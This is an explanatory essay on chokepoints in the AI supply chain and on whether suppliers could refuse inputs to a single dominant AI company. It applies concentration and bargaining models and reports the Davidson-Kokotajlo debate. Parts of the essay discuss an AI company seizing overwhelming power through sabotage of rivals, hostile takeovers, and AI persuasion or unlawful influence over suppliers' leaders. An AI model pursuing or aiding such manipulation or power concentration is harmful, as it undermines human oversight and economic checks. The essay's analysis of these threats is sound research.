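# Chokepoints in the AI supply chain, and which physical inputs could be withheld from one dominant AI company

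## Could suppliers hold back one dominant AI company?

The AI supply chain is the sequence of firms that turn ore, quartz, gas and electricity into the computers that run AI models. It includes mining companies, refiners, makers of precision machines, chip factories, data centre builders and power utilities, and an AI company typically owns little of it. Some steps have hundreds of sellers, others have two or three, and one has only ASML, a Dutch company whose EUV lithography machines print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. A chokepoint is a step that few actors control and that buyers cannot replace soon enough to help them.

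A dominant AI company, meaning one with much better AI than anyone else, would have something like an unlimited staff of excellent engineers. Those engineers would run on chips, and building what they designed would take machines, robots, factories and materials, nearly all of which belong to other people. The owners could refuse to sell, alone or together, or they could charge enough to keep much of the gain for themselves. Either response might keep the company from growing more powerful than everybody else combined, but how well it works probably differs a good deal from one input to the next.

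### How one company might outgrow the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, August 2025), Tom Davidson, who studies the transition to very advanced AI, asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce most of the world's output without fighting anyone. The essay is mostly about countries, and he calls his conclusions speculative and lightly held. He considers the objection that no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, for example, it would have to rediscover ASML's progress before it could make more chips. Davidson does not think this would stop a country that already produces more than half of world output, because it could endure a slump (in his example, output falls to a third everywhere) and still come out ahead.

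A company starts from a far smaller base, and Davidson discusses this case in a separate appendix, where the company proceeds in two steps. It must first gain a monopoly on frontier AI, the most capable systems in existence. It might get a temporary lead by automating its AI research before its rivals do, then entrench that lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors. With a monopoly, it would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, weighted by quality.

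Thinking alone does not produce goods, so the company must then acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and infrastructure. Davidson puts the productive stock outside the company at about $400 trillion. If the company spent $1 trillion a year, which is more than the US government spends on physical capital, it would buy only one four-hundredth of that stock each year. Buying would be too slow, so the company would have to build machines that build more machines. On assumptions Davidson calls generous, they would have to double about once a month for the company to overtake everyone else before a rival's AI caught up.

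Davidson thinks this is plausible but unlikely, because the company would need the monopoly, the self-replicating machines and a government that stood aside, and the government would have strong national security reasons to step in. He later came to think it somewhat more likely, though he would still bet against the company. His first estimate assumed the robots that would exist just after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). He now thinks it should assume those that would exist at the end of a software intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI doing AI research on existing chips. By then the company would have better AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots.

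Both steps require buying from other firms, chips for the monopoly and nearly everything else for the physical expansion. Davidson's discussion of countries hints at how the bargaining might go. He imagines American AI directing workers in existing German factories to build new kinds of robot. Forethought's essay suggests that if several AI companies compete for those factories, the German owners might keep most of the profit, whereas a single AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of it for itself.

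### The exchange with Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, thought Davidson too cautious. In a written exchange that followed the essay, he argued that a six-month lead could be enough even for a small country, because the leader would be deep into an industrial expansion by the time anyone else had comparable AI. He also doubted the story about the German factories. He pointed out that in 1500 most of the world's labour and raw materials lay outside Europe and several European powers competed for them, yet the owners of those inputs did not get most of the gains. Armed force settled many of the terms in that case, and Davidson granted that military pressure could play the same part again. But a company that has no army and trades with firms in well-armed states is in a different position from a colonial power.

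Davidson then argued that a company that wants to expand quickly will do best by drawing on the knowledge, skills and machines of existing firms, which may not cooperate unless they get a large share of the value. His examples were ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. The leading AI company, which both men called OpenBrain after the fictional company in *AI 2027*, could try to leapfrog these firms, but it would go faster by selling them access to its AI or by acquiring them. If it did try to leapfrog them, the second-place company could team up with them and reduce OpenBrain's lead. Davidson thought it unclear who would get the profit if OpenBrain's AI and ASML's know-how together yielded a much better lithography machine. ASML has a strong monopoly, and its outside option (what it gets if the deal fails) is to wait six months and deal with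 the runner-up.

Kokotajlo did not think this changed the basic picture. He argued that OpenBrain could buy ASML, by hostile takeover if necessary. It could also offer ASML's suppliers enormous sums to supply it instead, and build its own machines in less than six months. Or it could influence the people who run ASML, through persuasion far more skilful than any human's or through unlawful means. He added that ASML is probably about the best example of a monopoly that could oppose the AI company. Robots, manufacturing and raw materials are already less concentrated, so their sellers would be really hard to coordinate against OpenBrain.

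He also argued that a supplier that drove a hard bargain would end up with a great deal of money and little of importance to buy. OpenBrain would sell popular products to raise cash, spend it on materials and labour to build a robot economy, and keep its best AI and machines for itself. If that is right, a supplier that wants lasting influence has to be paid in something other than cash, perhaps in shares or access to the technology, and has to insist on this before OpenBrain can do without the supplier.

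Davidson agreed that ASML was one of the trickiest cases for OpenBrain. But he thought many parts of the semiconductor supply chain had monopolies about as strong as TSMC's, which he considered formidable, though weaker than ASML's. He doubted that ASML's knowledge could leak out easily, because so much of it is stored on machines with no internet connection or in employees' heads. Bypassing ASML and going to its suppliers would take many months, he said, because ASML built its factories from many years' worth of those suppliers' output. He conceded most to what he called Kokotajlo's strongest argument, that if OpenBrain could stop anyone else from developing comparable AI for years, ASML would have no other AI developer to wait for.

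He ended by naming the uncertainties that mattered most to him:

- How large the software intelligence explosion turns out to be.
- How fast industry can expand when that explosion is ending, which depends partly on how hard it is to build robots that replicate quickly.
- How long the leader keeps its monopoly on the best AI, whether through its head start or because it dares to sabotage others.
- Whether the leader can take nearly all the gains from trade with the firms it needs. This turns on how good its AI is at persuasion and strategy, and on whether it can rediscover those firms' insights with far fewer experiments than they needed.

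The two men's estimates of the timing, "less than six months" and "many months", were not very far apart. Both are guesses about something nobody has tried, but if the lead is six months, the difference between them determines the outcome. Kokotajlo's claim about robots, manufacturing and raw materials has had less scrutiny. It is an empirical claim about market structure, but neither man quantified it, and Davidson answered only the part about chips.

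### Why the question became public in August 2026

A year later the same idea reached a much larger audience through a rumour. On 14 August 2026 Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, discussed Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on the technology podcast *All-In*. According to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026), Baker said several people he trusted had told him that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". The fullest account is in Chinese, in 瓦砾村夫's *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (2026). In that account, Baker described a world with only Anthropic and governments, then said he would probably not bet on it because the company was a long way from recovering rockets. One of the hosts added that somebody would still have to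 deliver lunch. Both remarks were jokes, but they illustrate Davidson's point about physical capital.

Anthropic's staff denied the story. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, called it "completely false", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*, and the company's communications chief called it nonsense. Douglas said that whoever had told Baker this was lying. He said economic concentration was one of the company's greatest worries, that governments should not let any firm have so much influence, and that AI was the most competitive market in the world. Baker thanked him for setting the record straight but stood by a wider complaint, that serious people in Silicon Valley had believed the story because it fitted what Amodei says in public about the dangers of AI and the need to regulate it. Baker wanted as many separate AI systems as possible. David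 Sacks, another host of the podcast and formerly the Trump administration's lead on AI, had called the reported remark hubristic, and he later observed that Amodei's reply never addressed it directly.

The evidence that Amodei said it is thin, because it is hearsay from people Baker did not name. Those who deny it have an obvious interest in doing so, but they are also in a position to know. Amodei has not addressed the exact words, which doesn't settle whether he said them. His own post is more useful. He wrote that AI's structure tends to concentrate power in few hands, and that he does not think regulation is the cause. As Ma explained in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (2026), he attributed this tendency to scaling laws, the regular way in which models improve as developers put more resources into them. He thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download and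 run, help only somewhat, because they shift the concentration to those with the most computing power and chips, "roughly the frontier labs plus maybe hardware providers". The suppliers in Davidson's argument are among these hardware providers, which Amodei included only tentatively.

Anthropic's growth made the rumour easier to believe. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion by mid-August 2026. Even before costs, $65 billion is about one six-thousandth of Davidson's $400 trillion of physical capital.

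An essay on the dispute, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, explains why anyone inside an AI company might believe such a thing. It argues that an actor becomes a hegemon if it passes a self-sustaining threshold of power, its "escape velocity", before the actors it threatens can recognise the danger, coordinate and push back. It therefore compares the company's power and how quickly that power grows with how readily its opponents combine and how strong they would be together. Napoleon's France and Nazi Germany both expanded faster than their enemies could organise, and both lost when they slowed down and improbable coalitions formed against them. A company whose AI could replace most labour might go from $10 billion of revenue to tens of trillions in under four years, which may be too fast for a coalition to form. According to the essay, everyone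 else's combined power is greater for now, and a price war begun by Meta and a joint stand by large AI companies in favour of open-weight models are possible first attempts at resistance.

A commenter objected that copies of one company's AI could probably coordinate much better than AIs from different developers, which would further favour the hegemon, and the author accepted the point. The framework is qualitative and draws on a few wars, which are weak evidence about how firms behave, but it is still useful for thinking about suppliers. If everyone else's protection depends on combining in time, a sole supplier can act sooner than several hundred mining companies, because its board can decide in an afternoon without having to coordinate with other firms.

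### From mine to data centre

A supplier can directly refuse only the companies that buy from it. At the start of the supply chain, mining companies sell ore and quartz to refiners, who turn them into copper, aluminium, very pure silicon and small amounts of other metals such as gallium. Wafer makers buy the silicon and cut it into the thin discs on which factories build chips. Much of the refiners' other output goes into cables, magnets, motors and transformers, which are used in robots, power equipment and the chip factories themselves.

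ASML buys mirrors, lasers and many other parts from its suppliers, assembles them into lithography machines, and sells those to a handful of chip manufacturers. One of them is TSMC, a foundry, which is a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia, for instance, designs accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, and pays TSMC to make them. Three other firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside the accelerator. Joining processor and memory into one working unit is a separate step called advanced packaging, and TSMC does much of that too.

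Server manufacturers then build the finished accelerators into racks. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google buy the racks and install them in data centres, which also need transformers, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. The AI company usually comes last and rents computing power from the cloud company. However, the largest AI companies have started to commission their own chips and sites, and Google is both an AI company and a cloud company.

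An AI company rarely buys directly from ASML, so ASML usually has no order from it to refuse. To single out one AI company, ASML would have to either persuade TSMC to turn it away or withhold machines from TSMC, which would hurt all of TSMC's customers, including the runner-up that ASML might hope to deal with later. Even if ASML withheld new machines, those already in TSMC's factories would keep printing chips. Firms closer to the AI company in the supply chain, such as TSMC, Nvidia or the cloud provider, could more easily refuse to supply that one company.

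In Davidson's example, by contrast, OpenBrain wants ASML's knowledge so that it can make a better machine. It has to deal with ASML itself for that, and ASML can decline. Similarly, in the physical expansion in his second step, a company that wants a million robots will probably go directly to the manufacturers, and each of them will know who the buyer is. But if Kokotajlo is right about how many manufacturers there are, a company refused by one can order from another.

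## How to measure whether an input is a chokepoint

Kokotajlo's claim about robots, manufacturing and raw materials depends on how many firms sell each of them and how unequal those firms are. Economists usually combine the two in one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the sellers' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one seller's share in percent, and n is the number of sellers. A market with many small sellers scores close to 0, and a market with one seller scores 100², or 10,000. US antitrust agencies use the index to screen mergers, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* sets the threshold for a "highly concentrated" market at 1,800. That falls between the scores for five equal firms (2,000) and six (1,667). The threshold is a convention that the agencies adopted in 1982, raised in 2010 and restored in 2023.

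Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is often easier to picture. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), for example, has three sellers. The largest has about 57 percent of the market, and if the other two have 22 and 21 percent, the score is 57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174, equivalent to about 2.4 equal-sized firms. The largest firm accounts for more than three quarters of the score. But all three firms would have to refuse to sell to a buyer to cut it off completely, however small the third one is.

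### The AI supply chain on one scale

Researchers tend to measure the chip, mineral and electricity industries in different units, which makes them hard to compare. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored as many of these industries as possible on the HHI and published the data and code. The table gives the main scores as of July 2026, and its last column shows how many equal-sized sellers would produce each score.

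| Input | Sellers counted | Largest share | HHI | Equal sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | Firms | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Firms | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | Firms | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | Firms | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | Firms | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography machines | Firms | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
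| Gallium | Countries | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu grades the quality of each figure according to whether it comes from an official count, a calculation, a documented estimate or a stand-in for something nobody measures directly. The gallium figure comes from US government statistics. The figure for AI models is a stand-in, based on one day's traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Its customers probably switch between models more readily than most people do, so the real market may well be more concentrated than the figure of 1,150 indicates.

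Many sources group the smallest sellers as "other". Akimitsu counts these sellers in the market total but does not square their combined share, in effect assuming that they are numerous and tiny. Every score is therefore a lower bound. This makes little difference where one seller dominates. TSMC's 90 percent share of advanced packaging gives a score of 8,100 by itself, and if a single rival held the remaining 10 percent, the score would rise only to 8,200.

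For some steps Akimitsu lists only the leading firm's share, but squaring that share gives a minimum concentration score. One firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, so that market must score at least 86², or about 7,400.

Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration rises along the supply chain from AI models back towards raw materials, and that regulators have paid most attention to AI models, where it is lowest. The rows that count firms support the rise in concentration as far back as ASML, but the gallium row measures something other than the number of firms.

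### Counting firms and counting countries

The table scores gallium by country, so its high score does not mean that it is almost as good a chokepoint as EUV lithography. A score by country treats all the firms in a country as one seller, which can only raise the number. If ten equal firms in one country made the world's whole supply of some metal, the market would score 1,000 by firm and 10,000 by country.

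The two scores can differ widely, as they do for AI developers. Akimitsu scores the organisations that produce frontier models at about 490 by firm in 2025. Their score by country was about 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. Akimitsu notes this difference and concludes that control over minerals is a matter for governments and largely beyond the reach of antitrust law.

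So the 9,804 for gallium measures what the Chinese government could do. China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024. The score does not show whether any one Chinese producer could deprive a buyer of gallium. That depends on how many producers there are and how much spare capacity the others have. Kokotajlo was talking about coordination among sellers, and he could still be right about that when the score by country is high. But a high score does suggest another way to coordinate sellers, since a government can order all those on its territory to stop at once.

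The same caution applies to leading-edge chip factories. Akimitsu's figure of 92 percent is the share for all of Taiwan, not just TSMC, although TSMC accounts for most of it.

### Why a cheap input can still stop production

A concentrated market matters to a buyer in two ways, because the seller can charge more or can decline to sell. How much the price matters depends on the input's share of the product's cost, which Akimitsu writes as:

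θ = p × x ÷ C

Here p is the input's price, x is the quantity that goes into one unit of the product, and C is the cost of making that unit. A standard result in economics is that a 1 percent rise in p raises C by θ percent. Suppose a metal makes up 0.1 percent of the cost of a chip (an invented figure). If the metal's price rises tenfold and the manufacturer uses as much of it as before, the chip costs 0.9 percent more, which is too small an increase to make anyone cancel a data centre. But if the manufacturer can't get the metal at all, it can't make the chip, however little the metal used to cost.

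Akimitsu concludes that minerals used in computing hardware are a threat because they could become unavailable, rather than because their prices could rise. Electricity is a partial exception because it is the largest operating cost of running a model, so its price affects the total cost, but it is a small share of that total once hardware is included.

This means that a supplier of a cheap input could slow a dominant AI company only by refusing to sell to it. If the supplier raised its price instead, the supplier would get richer and the company would grow about as fast as before, which is close to the outcome Kokotajlo predicted for suppliers that bargain hard.

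However, the low cost share also makes refusal harder to keep up. A company that would hardly notice paying ten times the market price can offer that much to a trader, a small producer or another manufacturer with stock, and one of them will probably accept. Refusal would therefore hurt most when an input is cheap and essential, but leakage (goods reaching a refused buyer through someone else) is also most likely then.

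### What market shares leave out

Market share shows who sells an input today, but not how long a buyer would need to find or build a replacement, and some very concentrated markets look easy to enter. In *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin reviewed the Emerging Technology Observatory's database of chip-making inputs, using data from about 2021. Japan had 88 percent of the market for wafer handlers, which move the silicon discs around. But the database describes these machines as relatively simple, and the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also made them, so Lin thought those countries might be able to expand production. The furnaces that grow silicon crystals also have few suppliers but are low in value and complexity. American firms had about the same share of the market for rapid thermal processing tools, which heat wafers very quickly, as Japan had for wafer handlers. Lin considers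 these tools a significant chokepoint because several steps in making a chip depend on them.

Power, by contrast, has many sellers but a long wait. Akimitsu gives it no HHI because the shortage comes from the grid, not any firm's market share. A typical new American power plant waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid. Even if nobody has refused to supply it, an AI company might find this delay a worse obstacle than a market with two sellers.

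A buyer that is refused an input can keep going until its stock runs out, so the interruption lasts roughly the substitution time minus the time the stock covers. If a replacement takes eighteen months and the buyer has six months' supply, it goes without for a year. If it has two years' supply, a refusal causes no interruption, as long as the buyer doesn't want to grow. A company that expects a refusal can stockpile in advance, which is easiest when the input is small and cheap.

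Machines are different again, because the buyer does not use them up. Cutting off electricity takes effect within seconds, whereas refusing to sell lithography machines or robots limits growth but doesn't reduce current output until existing machines break. This could still be decisive in Davidson's scenario, because a company that has to double its stock of machines every month needs new ones from its suppliers unless its existing machines can build more of themselves. But if the danger is what a company could do with the chips already in its data centres, withholding new machines comes too late. Withholding spare parts and maintenance falls somewhere in between, because installed machines still depend partly on their suppliers.

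### Whether the remaining suppliers are enough

Electricity markets have a better test for refusal than the HHI. Electricity is hard to store, demand barely responds to price from one hour to the next, and on a hot afternoon even a modest supplier can be indispensable. Sheffrin (2002), in *Predicting Market Power Using the Residual Supply Index*, warned that sellers in such a market can charge well above cost even with an HHI below 2,000. Sheffrin worked at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid, and proposed dividing what is left without the largest supplier by what customers need:

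Residual supply index = (total supply − largest seller's supply) ÷ total demand

If the result is below 1, the largest seller is pivotal, meaning the other sellers can't make up for its absence. In California's peak hour of 2002, supply was 49,474 megawatts and demand was 48,070. The largest supplier had 4,424 megawatts, so the index was (49,474 − 4,424) ÷ 48,070, or 0.94. That supplier had only about 9 percent of supply, which would add about 80 points to an HHI, yet the state could not have met demand without it.

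Several suppliers can be pivotal together. The grid operator's own later study, CAISO (2019), subtracted the capacity of the two or three largest suppliers instead of one. On its preferred assumptions, California could not have met demand without the largest three in 55 hours of 2018, or without the largest two in 20 of those hours. The operator's market monitors had projected about 500 hours for the three-supplier test that year, mainly because they counted supply and demand differently. These estimates differ by a factor of nine even though the experts could see every bid in the market, so we should not expect much precision for robots or memory chips.

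The index needs a change before it fits the case of one dominant AI company. A grid operator has to serve everybody, so it divides by everybody's demand. The AI company only has to serve itself, and if it can outbid other customers, it can take output that would have gone to them. The natural adaptation is:

Buyer's index = capacity of the suppliers still willing to sell ÷ what this buyer needs

Suppose the company needs 15 percent of the world's HBM, and the manufacturer with 57 percent of the market refuses to sell to it. If that manufacturer stopped selling to everyone, and world demand equaled world supply, the ordinary index would be 0.43 and there would be a severe shortage. But when it refuses only this company, the company's own index is 43 ÷ 15, or 2.9. The company could buy everything it needed from the other two manufacturers, and the customers it displaced would have to buy from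 the firm that refused. If the second-largest manufacturer refused as well, the index would still be 21 ÷ 15, or 1.4, so all three would have to refuse before the company went short. A company that needed 40 percent of world output would be more exposed, because the same two refusals would bring its index down to 0.53.

So a rich buyer with modest needs is much harder to cut off than the HHI suggests, which supports Kokotajlo. The calculation favors the buyer, though, because it assumes that willing suppliers can divert all their output and that their products fit the buyer's designs. Existing contracts limit how much suppliers can divert. Sheffrin subtracts the electricity that the largest seller has already committed at fixed prices, since the seller gains little by withholding it. An AI company's own advance contracts protect it against refusal, while other customers' contracts reduce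 what it can buy at short notice.

The advantage also disappears if the company wants more than the world produces. If it wants twice the current output of a type of robot, its index is 0.5 even if nobody refuses to sell. A manufacturer with a tenth of the market can reduce the index to 0.45 by refusing, so even small suppliers can slow the company down, although none of them can stop it. On Davidson's assumption of monthly doubling, the company would soon reach this position, but by then it would presumably be making its own robots.

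### What economists object to

Economists who study particular industries distrust arguments that start from concentration. Berry, Gaynor and Scott Morton (2019), in *Do Increasing Markups Matter?*, criticised studies that treat a high HHI as the cause of high prices. A market may become concentrated because rivals merged, which probably hurts customers. It may also do so because one firm found a cheaper way to produce, or because customers could more easily find the best product. Any of these causes can produce high concentration together with high profit margins, so concentration has no single effect to measure.

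The HHI translates directly into a margin in one textbook case, the Cournot model, in which firms sell identical products and each chooses how much to make. The average margin, as a share of the price, equals the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1 divided by the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent). With HBM's HHI of 0.417 and an elasticity of 2, the margin would be 0.417 ÷ 2, or about 21 percent. But Berry and colleagues add that the model describes few real industries well.

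Two later papers disagree about how to use the HHI. In *On the misuse of regressions of price on the HHI in merger review*, Miller, Berry and colleagues (2022) argue that supply and demand determine both price and the HHI, so neither explains the other, though they accept that economic theory is consistent with the legal presumption against certain mergers. Nocke and Whinston (2022) find grounds for screening mergers solely on how much they would change the HHI, ignoring its level, which is all the table above reports.

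Akimitsu responds to these criticisms by arguing that most of the dispute is about where to draw the boundary of a market. He draws it around single steps that a manufacturer can't work around, and says a high score there reflects a real bottleneck. He is right that boundaries matter a great deal. Chip-making equipment as a whole looks competitive, since the top five firms hold 70 percent of the market and would add only 980 points to the score if they were equal in size, yet the category includes a machine with one seller. Broad trade statistics have the same weakness. In Atradius' *Concentration risks in the global AI supply chain* (2026), North America and Europe account for 55 percent of exports of AI-related raw materials and chemicals, but high-value products such as palladium and silicones dominate that total, and gallium makes up very little of it.

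But a narrowly defined input is not necessarily a bottleneck, since wafer handlers are about as narrow a category as EUV machines and still look replaceable. Akimitsu also concedes, citing the economist Carl Shapiro, that a large market share need not give a seller power over prices if new firms can enter easily or the buyer is powerful. A dominant AI company would be an unusually powerful buyer, and it might make entry easier by designing the replacement itself.

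The argument about causes matters less here than it does in antitrust. Whether ASML became a monopoly through better engineering or through mergers, a buyer it refuses has nowhere else to go for a new EUV machine. What a refusal would accomplish depends on how the buyer and the other suppliers could respond, and that requires several facts about each input:

- How many firms sell it, and how large the biggest ones are. With the buyer's own needs, this gives the number of firms that would have to refuse before it ran short.
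- How many countries those firms are in. If nearly all of them are in one country, its government may be able to organise a refusal that the firms could not organise themselves.
- How long a replacement would take, whether from another seller, another design or the buyer's own factory, and how much of that time the buyer's stocks would cover.
- Whether the buyer uses the input up or keeps it. Withholding power or gas can shut down existing operations, whereas withholding machines mostly prevents new ones.
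- How easily somebody else could resell it. A trader can pass on a drum of gallium or a crate of motors without anyone noticing, and software is easier still to transfer, but a lithography machine is roughly the size of a bus and would be hard to hide.

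## Why one supplier can refuse more easily than many

Even ASML would lose a sale by turning a company away. Whether a refusal is worth that cost depends on how much it changes. Suppose a supplier expects to be worse off if a dominant AI company succeeds, perhaps because the company would later replace it. If the supplier cares only about its own finances, it should refuse when:

Δp × L > π

A supplier that refuses to sell gives up a profit in order to lower the chance that the company comes to dominate. If dominance would cost the supplier ten times that profit, refusing is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance by more than 10 percentage points. The sole supplier of an essential machine might manage that. One of a hundred interchangeable suppliers would barely change the chance, because the company can order from another. Each of the hundred would therefore do better by selling, even if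 all of them were convinced that the company would ruin them.

A manufacturer that refuses to sell to the company often gives up less profit than it seems, because it can usually sell the same goods to a customer the company has displaced. It then loses only the premium the company would have paid. But in that case the company has found another source, so the refusal achieves little. Weighing a supplier's profit against its own losses also leaves out everyone else's losses, so even a sole supplier may sell when the rest of the world would much rather it didn't.

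### Sharing the gains

A supplier in a strong position can also negotiate a better price. The Shapley value is one standard way to estimate how much it could get. Suppose the parties join a negotiation one at a time, in random order, and each gets credit for the additional gain that becomes possible when it joins. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

If a deal worth 100 needs one company and one supplier, whoever arrives second completes it. Each arrives second half the time, so each gets 50. Now suppose there are three suppliers and any of them could fill the whole order. The company completes the deal unless it arrives first, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so it gets 75. The suppliers get 25 between them, or about 8 each. With n interchangeable suppliers:

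Suppliers' joint share = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

A hundred suppliers would share about 1 percent of the gain.

Inputs that the company can't do without have the opposite effect. If it needs m of them and each has a sole supplier, the deal is complete only when all m + 1 parties have joined. Each party is equally likely to join last, so the company keeps only 1/(m + 1) of the deal's value, or a quarter if there are three such inputs.

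Both results follow from a more general one. If the company needs k out of n equal suppliers, the suppliers together get k/(n + 1) of the gain. Ten suppliers would share 9 percent of the gain if the company needed one of them, 27 percent if it needed three, and 91 percent if it needed all ten. The suppliers' bargaining power, like their power to cut the company off, therefore depends on how much of their output it needs.

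One supplier's strong position does not strengthen other suppliers in the same supply chain. Suppose the company needs a machine from a sole supplier and a robot from any one of three manufacturers. The company and the sole supplier would each get 45 percent, and the robot manufacturers would share the other 10 percent. With a hundred robot manufacturers, their combined share would fall to about 0.02 percent.

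Under the same formula, a hundred interchangeable suppliers would raise their joint share from 1 percent to 50 percent by bargaining as one, but a hundred firms are also the hardest to organise. Two sole suppliers of different inputs, such as ASML and TSMC in a simplified chain, would reduce their joint share from two thirds to a half by doing the same.

These figures probably overstate what interchangeable suppliers would get. The Shapley value measures average contributions and does not predict what firms will settle for. If even two suppliers each had enough spare capacity to fill the order and competed openly on price, they would undercut each other until both made almost no profit.

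### What the length of the lead is worth

The Shapley examples assume that nobody gets anything without a deal. But Davidson's argument about ASML depends on what ASML could get by waiting. Nash bargaining, another standard model, accounts for this by giving each side the value of its outside option plus half of whatever remains.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a deal between ASML and the dominant company is worth 100. ASML could get 60 by waiting and dealing with a rival, and the company could get 20 by managing without ASML. These outside options add up to 80, which leaves 20 to split evenly, so ASML gets 60 + 10 = 70 and the company gets 20 + 10 = 30. If the company eliminates its rival, ASML's outside option falls to zero. That leaves 80 to split, so ASML gets 40 and the company gets 60.

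A longer lead has a similar effect without any sabotage. If ASML had to wait so long for the rival that the later deal was worth only 30, it would get 55. Each 10-point drop in the value of ASML's outside option reduces what it gets by 5 points. The company gains at the same rate by improving its own fallback, such as by getting closer to building a machine itself. Each extra month of lead can therefore help the company in two ways, because ASML has longer to wait and the company has longer to design a replacement.

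ASML still sells in all of these cases. It would refuse outright only if no price could satisfy both sides, which could happen if it expected the company's success to cost it a further 30 later. ASML would then want at least 90 to deal now and the company would want to keep at least 20, but they have only 100 to divide. A monopoly makes refusal possible, but a board that cared only about profit and expected little harm later would use the monopoly to charge more.

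### Divide and conquer

Suppose the company needs three of ten suppliers. Each supplier earns 5 by selling and loses 50 if the company wins, whether or not that supplier sold anything.

If exactly two suppliers sell, the company fails. The two sellers have no reason to stop, and none of the other eight wants to become the third, because it would gain 5 and lose 50. If all ten sell, the company wins and every supplier ends up 45 worse off. But a supplier that withdrew alone would be 50 worse off, since the company would still win with the other nine. These are the only stable outcomes. With fewer than two sellers, another supplier can earn 5 without helping the company win. With three, any seller would do better to withdraw, because the company would then fail. With four to nine, any supplier holding out would do better to sell.

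The suppliers together make 10 in the first outcome and lose 450 in the second, but the company can prevent the first by paying more. If it offers a supplier a profit of slightly over 50, that supplier will do better by selling, no matter what the others do. Making this offer to three suppliers would cost the company about 135 more than ordinary prices and would cause losses of 500 across the ten. The company may not have to pay the extra 135. If the suppliers believe it is willing to, each will expect to lose the 50 anyway and will accept the ordinary profit of 5. A sole supplier with the same profit and loss would hold out for at least 50, because it knows the company can't win without it.

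*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) showed that a monopolist can get customers to boycott a rival when the rival needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs. The traditional view was that the monopolist couldn't afford to pay customers to do this, because monopoly prices cost them more than they earn the monopolist. But if there are 100 customers and the rival needs 15, the monopolist has to sign up only 86. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, since the rival won't enter the market either way. As with the ten suppliers, everybody signing and nobody signing can both be stable outcomes.

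In another of their examples, the monopolist approaches 100 customers in turn and needs 90 signatures. Signing costs each customer 14, and success is worth 1,000 to the monopolist. Compensating 90 customers in full would cost 1,260, more than success is worth. But suppose it has already paid 70 of them a total of 980. That money is gone, the last 20 signatures would cost 280, and the 30 customers still unsigned are worth 300 to it, so it would carry on. The last 30 can see this and sign for nothing. The first 70 can foresee that outcome, so they also sign for nothing.

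The example assumes that the monopolist can make its customers take-it-or-leave-it offers. Otherwise, as Rasmusen and colleagues acknowledge, customers whose signatures were crucial could demand most of the profit. They also thought exclusion unlikely if customers could easily talk to one another, which gives the monopolist a reason to make sudden, short-lived offers. In a reply to critics, also titled *Naked Exclusion* (2000), they applied the argument to suppliers as well as customers and explained that no single victim has bargaining power because none can stop the scheme alone. They conceded that the leading US Supreme Court cases did not fit the theory, which still needed empirical tests.

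In a laboratory experiment reported in *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) found that when the seller had to offer every buyer the same terms, communication between buyers made exclusion less likely and drew more generous offers from the seller. When buyers could communicate but the seller could offer them different terms, exclusion became more likely. An AI company negotiating privately with each supplier could offer different terms, so it might not be enough for the suppliers to talk to each other.

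*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) gives a reason to doubt that a binding pact to refuse would work among many suppliers. If the pact took effect only when every supplier signed, each signature would be decisive. In the paper's model, one party makes offers to many others, each of whom is affected by what the rest accept. A scheme can make everyone's answer decisive, but it fails if each answer has a small chance of getting lost and the group is large enough. Suppose every supplier has a 1 percent chance of failing to reply to a proposed pact, for reasons unrelated to its merits. A pact that needs all of three suppliers would survive 97 percent of the time, and one that needs all of 200 would survive 13 percent. The organisers could allow for a few missing signatures, but then no individual supplier would be decisive.

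The same problem can arise inside a sole supplier, so ASML can refuse as a single firm only as long as its ownership is secure. Kokotajlo suggested that the AI company could buy ASML in a hostile takeover, which would leave the decision to ASML's shareholders. Segal treats takeovers as another case of one party dealing with many. If a bidder would reduce the value of the shares it didn't buy, every shareholder who sells harms those who don't. A small shareholder who doubts that its shares will decide the outcome may sell to avoid holding shares that lose value, even if all the shareholders would prefer the bid to fail.

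### How long an agreement can last

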